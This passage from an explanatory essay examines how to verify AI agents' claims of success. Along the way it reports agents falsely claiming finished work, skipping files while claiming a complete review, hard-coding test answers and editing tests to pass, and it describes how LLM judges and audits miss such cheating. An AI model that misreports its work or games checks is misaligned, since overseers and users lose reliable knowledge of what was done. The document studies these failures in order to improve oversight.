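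Other false claims look like ordinary mistakes. The agent that counted 14 to-do files gained nothing from the error. Advani's phrase lists can't distinguish an agent that reported a refund it never issued from one that issued a refund against the shop's rules and described it accurately. The second agent misunderstood the task, and its report repeats the misunderstanding.

Of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. But those cases came from users' complaints, and users seldom complain that an agent did more than it said. In the AppWorld records, which don't have this problem, agents also wrongly recorded success very often and apparently never wrongly recorded failure. This pattern may reflect an incentive, but an agent that records "success" unless it runs into an error would produce the same pattern without any reward for lying.

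Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which training never rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, then finishing a task and saying it was finished earned the same reward. The model could have learned to do either, and the difference would appear only on longer or duller tasks. A better grader wouldn't fix this, because the grader made no mistakes. The developer would have to add tasks that the model sometimes fails to finish.

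A direct test would train two copies of a current model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its reports and the other for checked outcomes, and compare each copy's false claims before and after training. Advani, Smyth and Yang show that agents' reports are often unreliable, but they studied models that were already trained, so they don't show whether optimisation made the reports less reliable. Rewards for convincing reports probably account for some of the false claims, but nobody has measured how many.

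### Training models to admit failure

If rewards can encourage false claims, they should also be able to discourage them. In the model above, a developer can raise d by checking more claims or raise h by rewarding admissions. But raising h gives an honest agent less reason to keep trying. If an admission earns half a point, the extra work that was worth 0.3 points to the agent is worth only 0.15.

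OpenAI largely avoided that problem when it trained GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed hardware or network access that the model didn't have. For other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or removed an image that the user asked about. When a task is impossible, a model that admits failure isn't giving up a success it could have achieved with more effort.

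The new model misled users much less often than o3 did:

| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

The figures for typical conversations come from a monitor that read the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. The improvement in those conversations is smaller than in the other tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the change. None of these rates measures how often the new model gives up on tasks it could have done.

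Later results suggest that this kind of honesty doesn't extend to every task. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this work. When these models left files unread, they claimed a complete review 48% of the time and misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, 94% of the time. One possible reason is that nothing stopped them from reading the files, and a model that has learned to report a broken tool hasn't necessarily learned to report that it skipped work.

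To reward honest admissions, a developer must also know which admissions are honest. OpenAI knew because it had made the tasks impossible itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) takes a similar approach with 385 simple factual questions, each appearing in the training data once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The model learns to reply truthfully when the user asks whether its previous answer was true. Because half of the answers are correct, a model that always confessed would be wrong half the time. A developer can't easily build such a set from long coding sessions, where checking whether "done" is true may take nearly as much effort as doing the work.

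## What a verification channel must be able to see

Checking an agent's claim that it finished a task is worth the effort only if the result tends to differ when the claim is false. The checker therefore needs access to evidence of the outcome, such as the database record the agent was supposed to change. The agent must not be able to alter that evidence except by doing the work. The verdict must also affect what the company keeps, because even a perfect checker does no good if the company publishes every edit regardless.

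### How far a verdict moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of success S after a claim of success C:

P(S | C) = P(C | S) P(S) / [P(C | S) P(S) + P(C | not S) P(not S)]

Suppose 40% of the AI tutor's lessons succeed and the tutor reports success after every lesson. Then P(C | S) and P(C | not S) are both 1, so the formula gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. The probability that a lesson succeeded is still 40% after the tutor reports success, however confidently the report is worded.

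Now suppose the company sets a short quiz. 90% of students who learned the topic pass it, and so do 20% of those who didn't. After a pass, the probability that a student learned the topic is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%. After a fail, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) ≈ 8%.

A pass multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, from 2:3 to 3:1. Passing a second quiz of the same quality, with unrelated errors, would multiply them by 4.5 again and bring the probability to 93%. If the same students bluffed their way through both quizzes, the second pass would add nothing. Bodhwani and colleagues had a similar problem when they averaged four LLM judges that tended to misjudge the same pairs of agents.

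A self-report can be informative if it varies, even when it is biased. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) compared language models' confidence in their own proposals with the proposals' exact scores. The models were systematically overconfident, even where their confidence ranked the proposals in roughly the right order.

### An agent that edits a sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when only the evaluator's access changes. An AI agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to sign up, with six attempts per run. If the evaluator accepted an edit, it went live. If not, the site went back to the last accepted version. The agent and the task stayed the same, but there were three evaluators:

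- Self-report: accepted any edit for which the agent gave a reason why it would help.
- Judge: a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that bloat the page.
- Measured conversions: accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

The sign-ups came from a program that simulated visitors. Each visitor's chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear sign-up prompt, how large the prompt was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The program ran on a separate network. At the start of every run, the researchers confirmed that the agent's side could not fetch a secret string from it.

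Park and Choi ran each evaluator three times, for 54 attempts in all. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement on every attempt, but 56% of its edits did not raise sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted edits that didn't help | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
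| Judge | 0.44 | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured conversions | 0 (by construction) | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups rose under every evaluator because the agent began by fixing large, obvious faults in the original pages. In one self-report run, its first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email box on the landing page and a named testimonial, claiming that each would help, but sign-ups fell to 91.

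An evaluator that accepts only measured gains can't accept a loss, so the zero in the table is not a finding. The judge's percentages imply that it accepted 4 of the 10 unhelpful edits and 5 of the 8 helpful ones, so its approval raised the probability that an edit had helped from 44% to 56%. With only 18 decisions, chance could easily explain that difference.

The judge accepted a restyled opening section with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23. It also rejected two rewrites, which would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it suspected broken links. It could work out a page's size from the files, but nothing in them showed how the simulated visitors would react to the page.

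The researchers invented those reactions, so a judge that understood real visitors very well might still have failed. Park and Choi reply that in real online experiments, most ideas that experts find plausible don't improve the metric (about two-thirds, by some reports), which supports the claim that plausibility is a poor guide to results. But they acknowledge that the size of the judge's error depends on how this simulator works.

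### The control task and the accept-or-reject variant

If the judge failed because it lacked access to the information it needed, it should succeed when the files contain all of that information. In Park and Choi's control task, success meant meeting five requirements that the judge could check by reading, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unproductive edits in this task, so its error rate fell from 0.44 to 0. The self-report evaluator's error rate was still 0.50 because it never checked the requirements.

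The comparison is imperfect because unproductive edits in the control task changed nothing, whereas the bad edits the judge accepted in the main task did damage. The researchers also adjusted the test along the way. In an earlier version, the judge saw shortened files and no list of changes, and its error rate on the control task was 0.17. Its improvement after it got the full files fits the explanation based on access.

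Another variant tested whether the measured conversions helped mainly by giving the agent better information. Normally, this evaluator told the agent how much sign-ups had changed. In three extra runs, it told the agent only whether its edit had been accepted or rejected. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0 in those runs and 113.0 in the normal runs, with wide overlap between the two sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from which edits the evaluator kept. In an early version where rejected edits stayed live, the choice of evaluator made no clear difference to final sign-ups, which shows why rejected edits have to be undone.

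Park and Choi call their experiment a pilot. It used three repetitions per evaluator, one agent model, one judge model, and simulated visitors who responded instantly and without noise. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance but did not freeze their preregistration.

They also changed the definition of their main measure. The draft counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect. By that definition all three evaluators score zero, because every bad edit the first two accepted reduced sign-ups. Counting harmful edits as errors is clearly more sensible, but preregistration is supposed to settle such choices before the results come in.

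### When the evidence is in the text

LLM judges did much better in a study of cheating by coding agents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 programming-contest problems in folders that also held test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by copying expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. The judges read each problem and the final program, and decided whether the program was a legitimate attempt.

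Excluding nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. However, there were only 12 known cases of cheating. People reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so there may be cases that every method missed.

Both results can be true because the judges needed different evidence. A careful reader can find the stored answers in a program that cheats by printing them, but the files of a web page don't contain its future sign-ups. Park and Choi reconcile the results in the same way, and the errors on the nine problems fit this explanation. Both of GPT-5's misses involved an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the test cases, so a program written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake.

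Gabor and colleagues' judges also checked only for cheating, not for whether the program worked. On the other 145 problems, 35% of the programs by Claude Code, one of the agents, were legitimate attempts that gave wrong answers. A company that measured success by the judge's approval would count all of these as successes.

A judge can miss evidence even when it is in the text. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that LLM judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on multi-file tasks. Advani's judges were also worse at detecting false success than simple word counts from the same runs.

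*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) isolated the effect of access by showing the same judges different amounts of the same agent runs. When several steps were collapsed into one or delegated work was hidden, judges lost about 31% of the verdicts they had originally got right, because they either got the answer wrong or gave no usable answer. When the earlier history was hidden, they lost 20%. Restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

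Some loss was likely whatever evidence was hidden, because the test started with only correct verdicts and a judge may not give the same verdict twice. But restoring the evidence made only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct wrong, so random variation probably explains little of the loss.

When evidence was missing, judges that simply gave a verdict were more often wrong, while those that first had to list their evidence more often gave no verdict. A company can respond to a missing verdict by looking for more evidence, but it may never notice a wrong one.

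### An independent measure of the wrong thing

In Park and Choi's main task, the agent sometimes removed email verification for new users. In one run this added 7 sign-ups, which counted as an improvement. The judge rejected the edit because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups, and its rejection was counted as an error.

The judge was arguably right. If the company wants real customers, sign-ups are a proxy M for the number of real customers G, and every fake or mistyped address increases the discrepancy ξ between them. If that edit counts as harmful, the judge accepted 5 of 7 helpful edits and 4 of 11 unhelpful ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an edit helped by 2.0 instead of 1.6.

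The agent had no way to fake the conversion count, which determined which edits stayed live. But the count was still the wrong measure because it didn't record whether the people who signed up were real. Park and Choi suggest using several signals or adjusting the count for quality. For example, the company could count only users who had confirmed their address, or only those still active a month later.

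### Kinds of channel compared

After comparing several ways to reward coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) concludes that no single one is enough. It calls users "the most faithful verifiers" for real-world tasks. Users do know best what they wanted, but the customer whose T-shirt order never changed couldn't see that the agent had failed. Other channels have different blind spots:

| Channel | What it sees | What it can miss |
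|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | How a program behaves on chosen inputs | Other inputs, poor design, damage elsewhere |
| Database state | What the agent changed | Whether the user wanted that change |
| Expert review | Quality and purpose | Faults that don't show on reading |
| Second party with access | Whatever it looks up | Whatever it doesn't think to look up |
| Delayed outcomes | Later effects on the goal | Small effects and their causes |

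Tests catch a faulty program only if they include inputs on which it fails. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten test cases per problem from the agents, yet three of Claude Code's programs passed all of them by using shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general, because none of the inputs made the shortcuts fail. Tests also stop being independent if the agent writes them. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore compares scores on agents' own tests with an evaluation that the agents never see.

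Passing tests doesn't make a program good enough to use. METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who wrote them. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the original problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

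Expert review is also noisy. The maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had accepted. To allow for this, METR divided the approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%. This correction assumes that reviewers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never approve a bad one.

Databases and other records of state show details that are easy to overlook on a screen. For instance, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, which barely changes how the spreadsheet looks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checks with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while an LLM judge agreed on 95. But such a program checks only what its author thought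 of, and it may apply the wrong standard, as when the PersonaCUABench checker marked agents as failing although they had correctly stopped at a draft.

A second party with access can follow up on things nobody listed in advance. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that can query but not change the recorded state after the agent finishes. In one case, the judge looked up who belonged to a group and found an outside address that appeared only in the recorded state.

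In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps. They had the same models judge 516 agent runs with and without tools for searching the web and inspecting files, databases and applications. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it finds. With access, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

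Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 without access, so a stronger judge can partly make up for seeing less. This is evidence against reading Park and Choi's result as proof that judge quality doesn't matter. More chances to look things up reliably helped judges that had access, but more reasoning did not.

A judge that reads the agent's own account of its work is less independent, though this may matter less than expected. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this with 21 agent configurations and 100 software problems. Judges saw an agent's code alone, with the agent's closing message, or with a message from a different problem. The predicted harm from the agent's own message did not appear, but the results were too noisy to rule it out for every agent.

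Delayed outcomes come closest to what the tutor company wants, but they can be too noisy to guide decisions. Suppose a change to the tutor raises the share of students who succeed a month later from 50% to 53%. The company tests 400 students from each version and keeps the change if the new version's students do better. It would discard this improvement by chance about 20% of the time, and it would keep about half of all changes that have no effect. Passing this check multiplies the odds that a change is a three-point improvement, rather than one with no effect, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which makes the check about as informative as the approval of Park and Choi's judge.

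Park and Choi suggest that an evaluator with noisy data should account for the uncertainty. If the company kept a change only when the whole 95% interval for its effect was above zero, it would keep 2.5% of useless changes but discard 87% of three-point improvements. To keep 80% of those improvements by the same rule, it would have to test about 4,350 students per version.

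## Correcting cheap measures with a few verified outcomes

A company that needs thousands of delayed tests to judge one small change will want to learn more from the records it already has. The tutor reports on every session at almost no cost, but collecting more reports won't reveal how often they are wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) likewise shows that when LLM judges compare pairs of answers, the comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for certain styles of presentation. A few trusted labels can test whether that preference is distorting the results.

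### How a small audit corrects a large record

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a proxy recorded for everyone with a small audit. The company picks some sessions at random and tests those students a month later. It then calculates

corrected estimate = average M over all sessions + average (G − M) over audited sessions

The second term subtracts the average discrepancy ξ found in the audit. Survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator. It is correct on average however bad the proxy is, as long as the audited sessions are a random sample of those the company wants to measure.

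With N sessions and n audits, the standard error is √[Var(G − M)/n + Var(M)/N], compared with √[Var(G)/n] for the audit alone. The proxy M therefore helps only if the discrepancy G − M varies less than success G does.

Suppose there are 10,000 sessions and 400 audits. G is 1 if the student learned the topic and 0 if not, and M is 1 if the tutor reported the session as done.

| | Poor reports | Better reports |
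|---|---|---|
| Reported done | 90% | 62% |
| Truly done | 58% | 58% |
| Wrongly reported done | 34% | 6% |
| Wrongly reported not done | 2% | 2% |
| AUC of the reports | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Corrected estimate, on average | 58% | 58% |
| Standard error, audit alone | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard error, corrected | 0.026 | 0.015 |

With the poor reports, G − M is −1 in 34% of sessions, +1 in 2% and 0 in the rest. Its average is −0.32, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58. The variance of G − M is 0.36 − 0.32² = 0.258, slightly more than the variance of G, which is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so the company would do just as well using the 400 audits alone. Using only the reports would give a success rate of 90% with a standard error of only 0.003, but that rate would be 32 percentage points too high.

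With the better reports, the variance of G − M falls to 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.078. Without the reports, the company would need about 1,110 audits to get the same precision, nearly three times as many as it carried out.

The audit also measures how useful the proxy is. About 168 of the 400 audited sessions will be failures. The tutor will have reported about 136 of these as done in the first case and about 24 in the second, and the company can use this count to decide whether to keep using the reports.

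### Choosing how much weight to give the reports

The company can also give the reports partial weight. *PPI++* (2023) does this by multiplying the proxy's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = average G in the audit + λ × (average M over all sessions − average M in the audit)

A λ of 1 gives the original correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the reports. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give a best λ of about 0.41 for the poor reports and 0.82 for the better ones. With these values, using the poor reports improves precision as much as adding about 27 audits. The better ones lower the standard error to 0.014, which would take about 1,220 audits without the reports.

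In large samples, the weighted version is never worse than the audit alone, but in small ones it can be, because the company has to estimate λ from the same audit. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation between M and G exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.05 for 400 audits but 0.24 for 20, about the same as the poor reports' correlation of 0.26.

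Even an unlimited number of reports multiplies the effective number of audits by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the reports and success. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correcting its scores can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

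This limit matters most for very good systems. Suppose the tutor improves until 92% of sessions succeed, while its reports are still right 92% of the time, as in the better case above. The reports now multiply the effective number of audits by at most 1.84, however the errors are distributed. So few sessions now fail that a report of failure is often a mistake.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

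An audit that checks what people have learned after a month still requires a month's wait. Medical researchers can face a longer delay, because a trial that counts deaths can take years. They often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks it into four conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The fourth and most demanding condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received.

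Suppose the tutor company uses a quiz at the end of each lesson as a surrogate for what students can do a month later. A new version of the tutor raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%:

| Tutor | Pass the quiz | Succeed later, if passed | Succeed later, if failed | Succeed later, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| New version, clearer lessons | 70% | 70% | 20% | 55% |
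| New version, drills quiz items | 70% | 50% | 20% | 41% |

Clearer lessons meet the fourth condition because a pass means the same as before, but drilling violates it. With drilling, more students pass and passing still predicts success, yet fewer students succeed. Statisticians call this combination the surrogate paradox.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are abnormal rhythms in the heart's lower chambers. Regulators approved it because patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death, so it must have harmed patients in a way that the arrhythmias didn't reflect.

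Prentice's criterion excludes such cases in theory. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls it conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". To check the fourth condition, researchers need true outcomes under the new treatment, which the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that passes the check for one treatment may still fail for another, just as the quiz is a good surrogate for evaluating clearer lessons but a bad one for evaluating drilling.

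Hidden common causes are another difficulty. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that a surrogate can satisfy the criteria even if there is no causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. The statistical model leaves out anything that affects both, such as a patient's general health.

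### The surrogate index

The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors extended the idea from one surrogate to many with a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures and background facts. The tutor company would fit the prediction on past students with known later results, apply it to students in a new experiment, and compare the average prediction for each version. With the quiz as the only measure, the index is 0.7 for a student who passes and 0.2 for one who fails. It predicts that the new version will raise success by 10 points, which is right if the version makes lessons clearer but wrong if it drills students.

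*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, nothing hidden influences both which version a student gets and how the student does. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: students with the same short-term measures and background do equally well later, whichever version they had. This is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the whole set of measures.
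- Comparability: the measures predict later success in the experiment as they did among past students.

Adding measures makes surrogacy more believable, because together they capture more of the ways a change could affect later learning, but it doesn't necessarily account for hidden common causes. If keen students both use the tutor more and learn more, past data will overstate how much extra use helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could then raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention while the index predicts a benefit.

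The index has done fairly well in commercial tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months to compare its predictions with real revenue. After the first month of data, they couldn't distinguish its estimate of the average effect from the true one. They also optimised a rule for choosing which customers to target, using the index as the goal. A rule optimised for one to six months of revenue instead did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

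*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the index on 200 experiments at Netflix. If the company had launched every change for which the index showed a significant benefit, 79% of those launches would have had a significant benefit after two months. They would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant two-month benefit. The paper also reports about 95% agreement on statistical significance, but high agreement was easier to reach because about 79% of the two-month results were not significant. Two months is also a short period for judging long-term effects, and the two-month results were themselves noisy.

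The targeting rule was optimised on the index, but it could only choose which customers to target. A tutor trained to raise the index could change the lessons, so it would have more ways to raise the short-term measures without improving the outcome. These results therefore support judging ordinary product changes by the index more than they support training a tutor on it.

### Why a correction expires

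Subtracting 32 points from every session's score corrects the average but leaves the sessions in the same order, so training on the proxy still rewards the same behaviour.

Training can then make the correction wrong. Suppose the company starts with the poor reports and trains the tutor to get more sessions reported done. The share reported done rises from 90% to 98%, but true success stays at 58%. If the company still subtracted the old correction of 32 points, it would announce a success rate of 66%, an improvement that never happened. A new audit would find that the average discrepancy had grown to 40 points.

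Another standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can do worse. It uses the proxy's sensitivity (the share of successes it reports as successes) and specificity (the share of failures it reports as failures):

estimate = (share reported done + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the poor reports, sensitivity is 0.966 and specificity is 0.190, so the denominator is only 0.156. Each extra percentage point of reported success adds 6.4 points to the estimate, and the rise in reported success from 90% to 98% would move the estimate from 58% to an impossible 109%.

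Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large error of this kind on real data. On biology questions, the small language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so error rates measured on one model did not fit the other. With error rates measured separately for each model, the Rogan–Gladen correction put the two about level, but the interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Weighted prediction-powered estimates, which also used each model's own labelled answers, put Gemma 14 or 15 points ahead, the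 right direction but too large a gap. Nobody had optimised either model against the judge, so a correction can fail just because the company has switched to a different model.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend a new audit for each system version or time period. They fit a correction on one version's answers, then check a small sample from each new version to see whether the average error is still zero. The correction held for three other versions but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "true" scores came from GPT-5, not from people, and a deliberately unhelpful system is easy for an audit to catch. The check covers only the average error, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When such cancellation matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range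 separately.

Such checks are more reliable when the proxy is good, because the discrepancy varies less from session to session. Suppose the company audits 400 sessions before training and 400 after, and the average discrepancy grows by 8 points. The company would detect this change about 59% of the time with the poor reports and about 92% of the time with the better ones.

For each audit, the company must draw a new random sample of sessions from the tutor students are using now. A fixed set becomes less reliable as the company keeps using it to choose versions, and an audit of only the sessions that students complained about will find far more errors than usual. Even a random sample can become biased if some students don't take the later test. Suppose 80% of the students who learned the topic take it, but only 50% of those who didn't. The audit alone would then put success at 69% instead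 of 58%, and a larger audit with the same pattern would be just as wrong. The corrected estimate is still 67% with the poor reports but 60% with the better ones, because the better reports partly make up for the missing students.

The company should also keep audited sessions out of the data it uses to train or tune the proxy. If it uses the same sessions to build the proxy and to measure its errors, those errors will look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their housing-price data it made the confidence intervals too narrow.

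### Audits that carry a penalty

An audit can also discourage false reports if the reporter loses something when the company catches one. As in the earlier example of a grader that sees only the agent's report, an accepted claim of success earns 1 point and an admission of failure earns h. The company audits a share q of all claims, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability s. An exposed claim earns nothing and costs a penalty of P points. An agent that knows it has failed can then expect 1 − qs(1 + P) points from a false claim, so admitting failure pays better when

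qs(1 + P) > 1 − h

Auditing 400 of 10,000 sessions gives a q of 0.04. If an audit exposes 90% of false claims and an admission earns 0.1 points, the penalty must exceed 24 points.

That condition covers only an agent that is certain it has failed. An agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of having succeeded is half as likely to be penalized for claiming success, so the company needs a penalty above 49 points to make it admit its doubts. But with a penalty of 249 points, the agent does best to claim success only when it is at least 90% sure, so it would report many completed sessions as failures. If audits sometimes fail students who did learn, the penalty also falls on honest reports.

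The condition fits a human contractor who knows the audit rate and wants to keep the fee. A trained model responds to a penalty only if the penalty changes its training. If the company audits a finished model and then fines the developer or cancels the contract, the model's behaviour stays the same until someone retrains it.

Even a penalty applied during training may not work as the formula implies. Many training programs limit extreme rewards to keep learning stable. If the program cuts every penalty to 1 point, the company has to audit more than half of all sessions, instead of 4%, for admitting failure to score better on average than a false claim. Rare penalties also make training erratic. In a batch with 20 false claims, there is a 44% chance that the company audits none of them, in which case training rewards every false claim in the batch. If the model almost never admits failure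 at the start, training also has few admissions to reinforce.

The formula also assumes all false claims are equally easy to expose. Suppose audits expose 90% of ordinary false claims but only 30% of false claims about students who memorised the answers. With a penalty of 25 points, an ordinary false claim earns about 0.06 points on average, less than an admission, while a false claim about memorised answers earns about 0.69. Training would then reward false claims about memorised answers while discouraging ordinary ones.

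## What happens when the check itself is optimised

Once a company uses a check to decide which outputs to reward or keep, as with the audits that often missed memorised answers, the check becomes a proxy too. Its verdict is the new M, and optimising for it can make its errors larger.

A check can fail in three ways when a system is optimised to pass it. The check may be incomplete, so that work can pass without doing the whole job. Its contents may leak to the system. Or the system may be able to alter what the check records.

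These failures can happen without any intent to cheat. Reddy M and Karmakar examined 32 ordinary attempts at each of a set of Python problems. On 13% of the problems where the attempts differed in quality, at least one attempt scored 0.8 or more out of 1 from a weak LLM judge but 0.2 or less when the researchers ran the code. A company that keeps whichever attempt the judge rates highest will sometimes keep one of these.

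### Tests that cover part of the job

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an incomplete check can miss. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as they liked. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test might check both together.

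Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, whatever their results on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size was only a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

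A positive gap can appear without gaming, although Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign of it. Suppose an honest programmer writes features that all work separately, but each pair has a 10% chance of clashing. The program passes every visible test, but a hidden test that combines three features involves three pairs and passes only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The visible tests were incomplete from the start, so the gap appears without any optimisation. In the programs that the researchers inspected, deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that couldn't work together.

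In other results, optimisation did make things worse. In one run, the search procedure found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, then replaced it with a program that just stored the answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Between step 10 and step 100, the gap between success on the measured task and success in realistic use grew from 26 to 58 percentage points.

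Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. A large test suite can also leave out a whole category of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 built another compiler under human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 valid programs. The compiler passed the entire suite and 83% of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program, and the suite had never tested whether it would reject one.

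### Right result, wrong procedure

A check of the final result can also miss what an agent did along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Advani's study. They checked whether the agent had followed the shop's or airline's policy, described that policy and the customer's data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

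Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one of these requirements, depending on the model and the type of task. Advani contrasts these cases with false success because the database is correct even though the model's conduct was wrong.

The extra requirements changed which model looked better:

| Retail tasks | Success by final result | Success with all requirements met |
|---|---|---|
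| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

GPT-5 was the judge, including for its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The count also gives all violations equal weight, whether a slightly wrong statement about baggage rules or a forbidden refund.

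The researchers didn't train any agent on these results, so the benchmark's check was incomplete before anyone optimised against it. But if a developer rewarded Mistral's model for its retail successes, about three-quarters of the rewarded runs would contain a violation.

### Faulty and leaked benchmarks

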